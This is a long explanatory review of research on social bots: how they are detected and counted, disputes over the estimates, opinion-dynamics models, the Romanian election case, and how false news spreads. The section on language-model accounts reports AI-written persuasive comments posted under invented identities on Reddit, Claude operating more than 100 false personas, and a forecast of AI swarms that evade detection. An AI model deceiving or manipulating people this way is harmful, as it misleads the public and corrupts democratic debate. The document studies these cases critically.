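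Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, object that counting bots this way is circular. To decide whether an account is a bot, a detector needs an assumption about how common bots are. If an account's behaviour is four times as common among bots as among people, and half of all accounts are bots, the account is probably a bot, at odds of 4 to 1. If only 15% of accounts are bots, the odds are 4 × 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.7 to 1, and it is probably a person. Botometer's ordinary score assumed that roughly half of accounts were bots, and an alternative score assumed 15%. Researchers who choose a threshold are in effect assuming a proportion of bots, which is what they want to find out. Klinger acknowledges the problem in her own work. She and a colleague had estimated that about 10% of German parties' Twitter followers in 2017 were bots,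 but a lower threshold used by the Pew Research Center would have given 37%.

Gallwitz and Kreil also checked what Botometer was flagging. In April 2018 it classed 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, which they suggest may be because the developers had added these accounts to the training data. When they repeated Klinger's study in 2019 with her threshold, Botometer flagged 270,572 followers, or 52%. They examined 109 of these and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once. They then inspected 121 accounts that another study had counted as bots in discussions of vaccines. Of these, 116 showed no sign of automation and were run by people, including a paediatrician and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five were fully or partly automated but harmless, such as a feed of research jobs.

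These checks discredit the two counts, but Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they give zero as the best guess for the German parties. Finding no bots among 109 flagged accounts suggests that fewer than about 3% of such accounts are bots, so there could still be several thousand. Gallwitz and Kreil did not check the accounts that Botometer had classified as human, and a sophisticated bot might also fool a person.

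### The detector builders' reply

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Botometer's developers, accuse the critics of generalising from one tool. They argue that politicians' accounts are a poor test because teams often run them, and that the critics counted partly automated accounts as human although Botometer defines them as bots. They also point out that researchers had been publishing detectors' weaknesses since 2013, and that platforms have removed malicious accounts after academics found them.

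The argument about definitions is partly valid for the German accounts, since several of those flagged had posted automatically from games or other networks. It does not explain the results of the vaccine study, where Gallwitz and Kreil found no automation of any kind in 96% of the accounts. The removals show that detectors can help to find botnets, but estimating how many bots a platform has is a different task. An investigator can succeed by finding one real botnet among many false leads, but counting those false leads as bots makes an estimate unreliable.

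Another defence cites independent tests. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reports that an older version of Botometer caught more than 90% of the bots in most collections. The survey is by Emilio Ferrara, who co-wrote the 9–15% estimate. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many people the detector mistakes for bots, which was the critics' main complaint.

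The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Cresci and colleagues accept that no detector finds every kind of bot and that nobody can assemble a representative collection of accounts whose owners are trying to hide. Like Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, they recommend checking a sample of results by hand in every study.

Checking accounts by hand does not settle how many are bots either. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of the debate over masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which researchers examined 500 randomly chosen Twitter users and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues, by contrast, labelled roughly 10% of accounts as bots across six political events. They had picked from the users who retweeted the most people or were retweeted by the most, and had told their labellers that bots tend to retweet more than they write and may have odd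 names. Some of the accounts they counted as bots may therefore have been people who retweeted a lot.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not produced a reliable current figure for the share of X users who are bots. Ng and Carley estimate that bots make up about 20% of the users who discuss major events, rising to 43% for the 2020 US election. They used about 5 billion tweets from about 200 million users, but the tweets came from seven events in about 2020 or earlier, and they identified bots with a detector called BotHunter. The rise during the election could mean that more bots were active, or that excited partisans post in ways that resemble bots. Ng and Carley call their average consistent with Musk's 2022 claim that at least 20% of Twitter users were bots. This is weak support because Musk was talking about the whole platform, while they studied only users discussing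 selected events.

Twitter's own figure was much lower. According to *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a paper on the reliability of social media sentiment, the company put false or spam accounts at under 5% of its "monetizable daily active users". This does not directly contradict the higher estimates, because it covers only the users the company counted as its daily audience, and a false account need not be automated. In a dataset used by the same paper, 43% of accounts are labelled as bots and produce 52% of the posts. The paper uses these figures to compare how much bots and people post, and they do not measure the share of bots on X. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which proposes a new bot detector, still cites the range of 9–15% from data collected a decade earlier.

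There is even less evidence for other platforms. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) looked for obvious automation among the posts and comments from a single hour, because no public detector existed for TikTok. Five accounts had each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times. Another 831 had commented more than once every three seconds on average, mostly with only emojis. No person could keep up the fastest of these rates, so the evidence of automation is strong. But the count is only a minimum, because this method would miss a bot that posts twice a day.

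### Language models and the loss of data

Wording is one of the main sources of evidence that an account is automated, but language models have made it less reliable. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) explains that repetitive or awkward wording came from the templates and simple programs that operators used, rather than from automation itself, and that it disappears when a good language model writes the posts. Some of the evidence comes from phishing, where detectors trained on messages by people became less accurate on messages by language models. TRACE-Bot reports that leading bot detectors have also lost accuracy.

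Published test results may overstate how well bot detectors work on new accounts. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), tests often split one collection at random, so detectors are tested on accounts like those they were trained on. The paper recommends training on old elections, testing on current discussions, and including very active people among the human accounts.

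An account's history and connections are harder to fake than its text, since a language model cannot give a new account five years of activity. But operators can take over old accounts instead, as the groups that faked Twitter trends in Turkey did years before good language models were available.

People cannot reliably replace software for identifying bots. Ng and Carley cite a study in which security students did little better than chance at the task. Suspicion from many people may be more useful. Elmas analysed more than a million checks that the public made with Botometer between 2020 and 2023. Accounts that many users suspected had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended later. This is only modest evidence that the users were right, because the scores depend on Botometer, which makes errors, and platforms suspend accounts for many reasons.

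Researchers have also lost access to much of the data they need to test any of these methods. Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, and public checks with Botometer fell from about 520 a day in June to none by early July. Botometer returned in September 2024, but it provides only past scores. Researchers still use it, for example in *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X. Reddit restricted access too, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues describe the resulting programmes as much more limited than the old access.

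Closing the interfaces hindered deceptive bots less than useful ones, because operators of deceptive bots can run accounts from real or virtual phones, as any user would. Posts by Reddit's useful bots fell almost to zero when the new rules took effect in July 2023 and only partly recovered, though their numbers had been declining since early 2022.

Platforms can still see far more than outsiders and can test an account directly. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a test that X introduced in October 2026 to check whether a person is running a suspicious profile. Such a test could stop a fully automated account. It would be less effective against a cyborg, whose owner can pass the test and then let the software run the account again, and it would not show how many other accounts that person has.

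## What automated accounts change

Even a correct count of bots would not measure their effect on other people. A hundred thousand accounts that nobody reads may matter less than fifty that push a video into millions of feeds. Bots can persuade the people who read their posts, produce likes and shares that ranking algorithms and trend lists count as popularity, and make an opinion look more common than it is. A survey of people who saw bots' posts can detect persuasion, but it would leave out a voter who saw only a real candidate's video that bots had pushed up the ranking.

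### Persuasion, popularity and apparent majorities

Persuasion is probably the hardest of these, since a bot has to get a stranger to read a post and then believe it. In the Dutch experiment on development aid and tax deals, posts by other participants had no clear effect on people's opinions, even though those people had agreed to read them.

False engagement avoids this problem because the bot never has to convince anyone. Suppose a site ranks videos by likes. One video has 900 likes from people, and another has 600 from people and 400 from bots. The second leads by 1,000 to 900, and the extra viewers it gains add real likes, which remain after the site removes the bots. Pescetelli (2022) argues that a bot could influence a whole population by distorting a recommender system's estimates of people's preferences, without direct contact with any of them. The fake trends in Turkey show that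 operators can distort a trend list this way, but not how many readers changed their minds.

Bots can also create a false majority. People often judge what others think from what others say, and according to the theory of the *spiral of silence*, those who believe they are in the minority keep quiet. This makes their side look even smaller, so more of them fall silent. The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) describes a simulation of this process at the University of Duisburg-Essen, with 1,000 virtual users evenly divided at the start. In the researchers' paper, bots making up 2–4% of a highly polarised network were enough to tip the debate in about two out of three cases.

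The virtual users stopped voicing their opinions but did not change them, so a secret ballot would have had the same result. The danger is greater where officials read comments to find out what the public wants.

### Why a weak bot might reach further

Earlier research found that bots have few human contacts but that their messages sometimes spread widely. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) suggest that having few contacts may help the messages spread.

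Their model has 144 users arranged in a ring, each linked to the 12 nearest. Every user holds three beliefs, and each belief has three possible versions, such as three theories about where the coronavirus came from. At each step, one user sends a neighbour a belief on which the two differ. The neighbour adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they have in common:

p = 1 − (number of beliefs on which they differ ÷ 3)

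Users listen most to people like themselves, and two users with nothing in common cannot influence each other. The bot holds three beliefs that never change, one of which nobody else holds at the start. The outcome is the share of users who end up with that belief.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on two of their three beliefs, so Ben has a two-thirds chance of adopting what Ana sends him. The bot then changes Ana's mind about one of the shared beliefs, and the chance falls to one third. If the bot quickly changes her mind about the other one too, the chance falls to zero, and Ana can no longer pass anything on to Ben. A less active bot would have given Ben time to adopt Ana's new belief, so that they again shared two.

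Keijzer and Mäs varied the bot's connectedness (the share of users it could reach directly) and its activity (the probability that it sent the next message) from 5% to 95%. They ran the simulation 25 times for each of 100 combinations. The table gives results for a bot with an activity of 15%. The published percentages are taken as shares of all users, the reading that fits the paper's other results.

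| Bot linked to | Direct contacts who hold the foreign belief | Other users who hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of users | 5% | 79% | 84% |
| 95% of users | 73% | 4% | 77% |

The weakly connected bot did better, but only by seven points, and the well-connected one still won over most of the population. High activity could reduce the bot's success more. For a bot linked to 95% of users, raising activity from the lowest level to the highest cut its success among direct contacts from 84% to 55%. Keijzer and Mäs had not expected this. They think users who adopt the foreign belief later drop it if none of their friends hold it.

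The pattern held under several changes to the model, such as letting users post to all their contacts at once, making some links one-way, and giving some users more contacts than others. It reversed in one case, when the bot was linked only to the twelfth of users with the fewest contacts and more activity helped it slightly. This bot also did a little better than one linked to the twelfth with the most contacts, perhaps because small, close-knit groups reinforce a new belief.

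Keijzer and Mäs call the effect a largely untested hypothesis, and some of their assumptions favour the weak bot. The simulation runs until beliefs can no longer change, whereas an election campaign may end before slow persuasion has had much effect. Every version of a belief is also equally convincing in the simulation, so no user rejects the bot's claim because it is absurd. If the effect is real, it makes influential bots harder to detect, because quiet bots leave less evidence and detectors already make many errors with busy ones.

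### A model in which stronger bots do better

Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, reach a different conclusion about strength. Their users express one of two opinions, 0 or 1, at each step, and the more often they remember others expressing 1, the likelier they are to express it themselves. Without bots, every user settles at the same probability of expressing 1:

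p* = c ÷ (1 − m)

Here c is a constant push towards opinion 1, and m is the total weight of remembered opinions. If c is 0.2 and m is 0.5, everyone ends up expressing opinion 1 with probability 0.4.

A bot expresses opinion 1 with a fixed probability, η, whatever anyone else does. Singh and colleagues prove that a single bot moves every user towards opinion 1 if η is greater than p*, and that this threshold is the same for every connected network. If the bot makes up the same share α of the influence on each user, the new long-run probability is

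[(1 − α) × c + α × η] ÷ [1 − (1 − α) × m]

With the same c and m, a bot that always expresses opinion 1 raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.41 if it has 1% of the influence, to 0.51 if it has 10%, and to 0.60 if it has 20%. So the theorem guarantees the direction of the shift, but the shift may be tiny.

More influence always helps this bot because the weights that users give each other never change, so Ben listens to Ana as much after the bot has converted her as he did before. In Keijzer and Mäs's model, he listens to her less once she has been converted. Their model fits a real platform better if people lose touch with friends whose opinions move away from theirs, which a personalised feed that favours like-minded posts would make more likely.

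Singh and colleagues also work out when bots on opposite sides cancel each other out, and suggest that this could guide the design of "counter-bots" against a detected campaign. Cancelling a campaign exactly would require knowing how much every account influences every other, which nobody can measure on a real network. Counter-bots that posed as people would also deceive the users they were meant to protect.

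### What researchers measured on Twitter

In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) measured how much attention bots received during two periods of mass protest. About 630,000 Twitter accounts discussed the first, the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017, and about 880,000 discussed the second, the first weeks of the French Yellow Vests movement in late 2018.

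The researchers' classifier labelled roughly four in ten accounts as unverified bots. Fewer than 1% behaved like bots but had Twitter's blue check mark, which the company did not yet sell. These belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures. Users retweeted the verified accounts far more than the unverified bots, even after adjusting for followers and activity. The unverified bots got slightly more retweets than accounts classed as human. Bots did not explain why some news outlets were more prominent on Twitter than on the web, since people retweeted those outlets at least as much as bots did.

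A bot share of four in ten is far above even the disputed estimate of 9–15% for Twitter as a whole, so the "bots" probably included many people who post often. This makes the small advantage of bots over humans hard to interpret. The much larger advantage of verified accounts is a more reliable finding. Retweets do not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and González-Bailón and De Domenico did not test whether bots hijacked hashtags or manipulated the ranking. They think bots may be more successful at both.

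Evidence on opinions comes from a study of accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, an organisation close to the Russian government. The accounts posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. People ran many of them, so the case is more about covert accounts in general than about automation. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election. They also collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed, and used Twitter's lists to identify posts from the Russian accounts.

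By a rough calculation, 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian campaign's posts, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's timeline received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent received none. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so most of the posts went to people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

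Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure changed their views more between April and the election. They found no meaningful relationship with positions on eight issues, with political ideology, or with how far apart people thought the candidates were. The estimates averaged about 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 for 17 of 18 outcomes. That limit is fairly loose, since switching on X's algorithm in 2023 had an effect of only 0.12.

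The estimated effect on votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% range from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so even the top of the range would have moved the margin in the whole electorate by only about a third of a point (0.78 × 0.21 × 2, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other). Trump won Michigan by less than that, but Hillary Clinton would also have needed Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where he won by more than 0.7 points. If Twitter users in those states resembled the national sample, Twitter posts are unlikely to have decided the election.

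The study was observational, and people who follow accounts that share such material differ from those who don't. It counted the posts that reached a timeline but could not measure which ones people read. It also left out Facebook and the publication of hacked documents, so it cannot show whether Russian interference as a whole affected the election.

Keijzer and Mäs argue that studies of direct contacts miss indirect influence. This objection applies only partly to Eady and colleagues, because most of the exposures they counted came from retweets by ordinary accounts, and the share reached 75–80% by election day. They would still have missed claims that followers repeated in their own words. They also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, and so feeding distrust of the election result. If so, exaggerated reports about bots can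 cause some of the harm that people attribute to bots.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok. On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the result. According to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), the court relied partly on declassified intelligence findings about Russian influence operations.

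The declassified documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 but had done little before those two weeks. The documents also described payments to influencers, whose videos lacked the labels required for election material. The alleged method was therefore mostly false engagement, in which coordinated accounts would make videos about Georgescu look popular so that TikTok's algorithm would recommend them to real voters.

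Later findings supported parts of this account and complicated others. TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert networks aimed specifically at Romanians during 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu with offences against the constitutional order, which he denies, and said they had evidence of a Russian disinformation campaign. But in December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop had reported that the tax authority traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The campaign's videos helped Georgescu, though it is unclear whether anyone in the party intended that. Some of the apparent manipulation may therefore have been domestic.

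In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined when a court may cancel an election. It advised against basing such a decision solely on classified intelligence and noted the difficulty of proving that a social media campaign affected a result. Romania repeated the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won.

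None of the published evidence shows how many votes the accounts changed. The fake accounts may not have caused TikTok to recommend Georgescu's videos. Many Romanians were also angry with the established parties and may have liked what he said. With TikTok's internal records, analysts could rerun the ranking without the suspicious likes, comments and views, and see how many fewer people would have been shown the videos. That would measure the accounts' effect on feeds, but their effect on votes would remain uncertain.

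The European Commission can demand such records. On 5 December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections in the EU (European Interest, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*). Twelve days later, it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the proceedings cover the manipulation of TikTok's recommender systems by coordinated or automated accounts, and TikTok's policies on political advertising. The legal question is whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections, so the Commission could find a breach without proving that any votes changed.

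The case was still open in autumn 2026. DailyBusiness.ro reported that on 8 October Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission was requesting a large amount of information and evidence from TikTok and that more could come from other European elections. A breach could cost the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In November the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the For You feed draws users into harmful "rabbit holes", but this was part of separate proceedings that began in February 2024, nine months before the Romanian vote. TikTok had not yet been fined under the Act, according to EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

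### Accounts run by language models

The Internet Research Agency needed staff to write as Americans. Language models can now do this work, and an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich suggests they can do it persuasively. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. The other users did not know they were in an experiment. Some of the researchers' accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

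In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Comments tailored to the reader's guessed age, sex and politics earned them about 18% of the time, untailored ones about 17%, and human ones about 3%. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

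The comparison with people is weaker than it appears from those figures. Some ordinary commenters quickly write a single line, while every AI comment was a serious attempt to win the argument. An invented trauma may also persuade readers because they feel sympathy or do not want to contradict a victim, and a person could tell the same lie. Visitors to this forum have asked for counterarguments, which is unusual on social media. A delta records that someone reported a change of mind, but not whether the new opinion lasted. The experiment did show that AI accounts can take part in a political forum for months and get real people to say they have changed their minds. The small difference between 18% and 17% also gives little support to the fear that personal tailoring makes such messages much more persuasive.

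Documented campaigns have had less visible success. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that a commercial operator had used it to run more than 100 false personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote posts and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator was aiming for long-term relationships, which view counts would not measure well. Later that year the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 false accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government, partly with AI-generated videos. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, but real engagement appeared limited. The far larger Chinese network that X reported in August 2026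 did no better with its posts about data centres.

These cases probably under-represent successful campaigns, because investigators can describe only the ones they find. Still, the cases suggest that producing text at low cost does not solve the operator's main problem, which is getting people's attention.

In January 2026 Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues argued in *Science* that this could change. Their article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describes groups of AI-run accounts with lasting identities and memories. Such a *swarm* would pursue a common goal with little human supervision, vary its wording to avoid detection, and adjust its approach to how people respond. Their main worry is a false consensus, in which people adopt a view because many apparently independent strangers seem to hold it. They also warn that swarms could fill the web with text from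 which later language models would learn the same claims.

Some of what this forecast describes already exists. The operator in Anthropic's report used one model to coordinate many personas, and the Zurich accounts performed competently in discussions with people. No published study has shown a swarm changing the result of an election or the opinions of a large population. Accounts that join small communities and persuade people slowly would resemble the bots that do best in Keijzer and Mäs's model, but nobody has yet tested that strategy on a real network.

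## How resharing spreads false news

Most of the Russian posts that reached American Twitter users in 2016 reached them through retweets by ordinary accounts. False stories that have nothing to do with bots or foreign governments spread the same way. When someone shares a post, it reaches people who don't follow its author, and some of them share it too.

### Why small changes in sharing matter

The size of a cascade depends on how many new people see each share and how likely each of them is to share the post again. Multiplying the two gives the *reproduction number*, R, a term from the study of epidemics:

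R = new viewers per share × chance that a viewer shares

Suppose that each share of a false story reaches 50 new people, and that each of them has a 0.018 chance of sharing it. R is then 0.9. The original post leads to 0.9 shares on average, those lead to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 more, and so on. Mathematicians call this a *branching process*. Counting the original post, the average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

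With an R of 0.9, the total is 10. If the chance of sharing falls to 0.016, R falls to 0.8 and the total to 5, so an 11% cut in people's willingness to share halves the spread. The same cut has much less effect on a story that was already spreading poorly, lowering an R of 0.5 to 0.44 and the total from 2 to 1.8. If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because the cascade can keep growing until there are no new people to reach.

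Individual posts vary widely around these averages. Even with an R of 0.9, about 40% of original posts get no shares at all (0.982⁵⁰), and a few very large cascades pull the average up to 10. With an R of 0.8, about 45% get none, so the change would be hard to notice in typical posts. According to *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, most real cascades also die out early and a few grow explosively, often because of a handful of key accounts. The simple model leaves those accounts out, since it gives every share the same 50 viewers.

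### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known evidence that false news spreads further than true news comes from a study of Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), *The spread of true and false news online*. They looked for replies that linked to an article by one of six fact-checking organisations, then collected the post each reply was answering and all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

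True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The users who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less, so large accounts did not explain the difference. After adjusting for such characteristics of the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

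Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty as one reason people reshare false news. For about 5,000 users, they compared the stories each person retweeted with a sample of the tweets that person could have seen in the previous 60 days. False stories differed more from those tweets than true stories did, and replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers do not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

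Bots did not explain the difference either. The main results held whether or not the researchers removed suspected bots, and bots sped up true and false stories about equally. The researchers used an early version of Botometer, whose errors make it a poor tool for counting bots, but a second detector gave the same result. The finding would be wrong only if the detectors missed many more of the bots that spread false stories than of those that spread true ones.

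The comparison is narrower than the popular claim that lies travel faster than the truth, because it included only true stories that a fact-checker had thought worth investigating. These may spread differently from ordinary news. Vosoughi and colleagues partly answered this objection with a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. Three students judged whether these stories were true, and the results were nearly identical. Twitter showed people a chronological feed for most of the study period, so false stories apparently did not need ranking by engagement to gain an advantage. The study did not measure the size of that advantage on today's X.

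### Larger cascades, but the same shape

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread more deeply than true ones, through longer chains of retweets, and more broadly, with more people at each step. But large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared true and false cascades with the same number of people, and found that the differences disappeared. When they compared videos, pictures, news and petitions in the same way, differences in shape remained, so the method can detect them.

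The branching model shows why a more contagious story need not spread in a different pattern. Consider a cascade of three posts. Either two people shared the original, or one person shared it and someone else shared that share. In both cases 150 people saw the story, 2 shared it and 148 did not. If p is the chance that a viewer shares, the probabilities are:

- Two direct shares: 1,225 × p² × (1 − p)¹⁴⁸
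- A chain of two shares: 2,500 × p² × (1 − p)¹⁴⁸

The first number in each line counts the possible pairs of sharers. The rest of each line is identical, so the chain is about twice as likely for any value of p. Raising p makes large cascades more common but doesn't change the mix of shapes among cascades of a given size. In his slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul shows that the same holds for two standard models of contagion.

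True and false stories of the same size travel in similar chains of reshares, so a warning on stories with long chains would apply to true ones just as often. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*, Ugander explains that platforms could use such a warning if false stories travelled in unusually long chains. Juul concludes that platforms should instead try to make false stories less contagious.

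Another reason to distrust the findings about shape is that Twitter's data link every retweet to the original post, even if the user saw it through a friend's retweet. Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer each cascade's real path from who followed whom and when each person retweeted. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt over 40,000 of these cascades under different assumptions, such as giving more weight to recent retweets or to accounts with many followers. In cascades of more than about 100 people, fewer than a fifth of the links typically matched between versions. The depth and breadth of the cascades also changed. The number of people in a cascade doesn't depend on these assumptions, so the finding that false stories grew larger is the most secure part of the original study.

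Even that advantage may vary by subject. In a small experiment with everyday British news, *Everyday non-partisan fake news* found no overall difference in how often people shared true and false stories on Twitter. They shared more false stories about health but more true ones about immigration and the economy.

### Who shares false news

A small number of people do most of the sharing of false news. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched 664,391 Twitter accounts to American voter records and followed them from August to November 2020. The 2,107 people they called *supersharers*, 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. Sharing of other political news was less concentrated, with 1.7% of the panel posting 80% of it.

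Supersharers were 58 years old on average, about 59% were women, and 64% were registered Republicans. At most about 7% seemed to be bots, and supersharers' posting times looked like everyone else's. Three quarters of their tweets were retweets, compared with a third for the panel as a whole. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues conclude that most supersharers probably just pressed the retweet button persistently.

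About 5.2% of the voters in the panel followed at least one supersharer. For the average follower, supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news that could appear in the feed. But fake news made up only about 4% of the political news available to these followers, compared with 1.7% for the average member of the panel. The study classified whole websites, so it counted an accurate article on a fake news site as fake and missed false stories in reputable newspapers.

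Even fewer people may start false stories than pass them on. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* found that ten accounts originated more than 34% of the material from unreliable sources over eight months, and 1,000 accounts originated more than 70%. Some originators are well known. In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, verified accounts made up less than 6% of the accounts that posted links to unreliable sources about vaccines but received about 34% of the retweets. Removing a few originators could therefore greatly reduce the spread of such material, though their followers might find other sources.

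### Who sees it

Sharing is a poor guide to what people see, because most people read much more than they share. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that among Facebook links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

A review by Budak and colleagues found that exposure to false news was usually low and very uneven. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. But Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Budak and colleagues argue that researchers and platforms should concentrate on the small groups who see the most false news, where the risk of harm is probably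 highest.

More recent figures from Europe look much higher. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers examined 500 posts per platform in each of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The sample was random but weighted towards widely viewed posts, to reflect what people saw. The table compares the results with those in Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

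| Platform | Misinformation, spring 2025 | Misinformation, October 2025 (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) |
| Facebook | about 13% | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) |
| YouTube | about 8% | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) |
| X | about 11% | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) |
| Instagram | about 8% | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) |
| LinkedIn | about 2% | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) |

The sample covered only posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. The researchers found the posts with keywords, half of which were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". They left out posts that were irrelevant or abusive, or that hinted at a false story without stating it. The ranges do not include the uncertainty from the choice of keywords. Someone who watches mostly football and cooking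 on TikTok could easily see very little misinformation, which is consistent with what Budak and colleagues found.

The two measurements are more useful for comparing platforms and dates, because both used the same method. Misinformation became more common on TikTok and YouTube, and about 43% of it across all platforms concerned health. Language models and video generators may be adding to it, since about 24% of the misinformation on TikTok and 19% on YouTube was AI-generated. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of such posts had a visible label.

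Science Feedback also compares accounts that repeatedly post misinformation with credible ones. On X, the misinformation accounts got about ten times as much engagement per post and follower in October 2025, up from about four times in the spring. Account size may explain some of this gap, because the credible accounts had many more followers, and large accounts often get less engagement per follower. The gap is also a poor measure of how much misinformation people see. In Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025), TikTok had the most misinformation but a gap of only about two to one, perhaps because its algorithm shows people many videos by accounts they don't follow.

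Online content can do harm even when people see few outright falsehoods. EurekAlert! describes a study by Allen and colleagues of 13,206 links about vaccines that circulated among roughly 233 million American Facebook users. They estimated that unflagged material did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as material flagged by fact-checkers. One unflagged story, a newspaper report about a doctor who died soon after being vaccinated, reached nearly 55 million people. Such a story can mislead people without containing a false statement, and it would not be counted in a measure of fake news sites.

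### Why people share false stories

Some people share false stories because they believe them, while others could have recognised the stories as false but did not stop to think. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these cases by asking some participants to judge each headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it. They attributed about half of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, a third to mistaken belief, and a sixth to people knowingly sharing them. These proportions may differ on a real network, because they come from a survey in which participants' friends could not see their answers.

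Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) emphasise habit in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*. Likes and comments reward people for sharing, and with enough repetition sharing becomes almost automatic. In one of their experiments, people with strong sharing habits shared 43% of true headlines and 38% of false ones. People with weak habits shared far less and were more selective, sharing 15% of true headlines and 6% of false ones. Across the studies, the 15% of participants with the strongest habits did 30–40% of the sharing of false news. They also shared headlines that contradicted their own politics, which partisan bias alone would not predict.

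If habit explains the sharing, the platform's design is more responsible for it. This resembles Clementson's argument that people learn what to post from ranking. But people who share a lot may differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups does not show that the platform's rewards created the habits.

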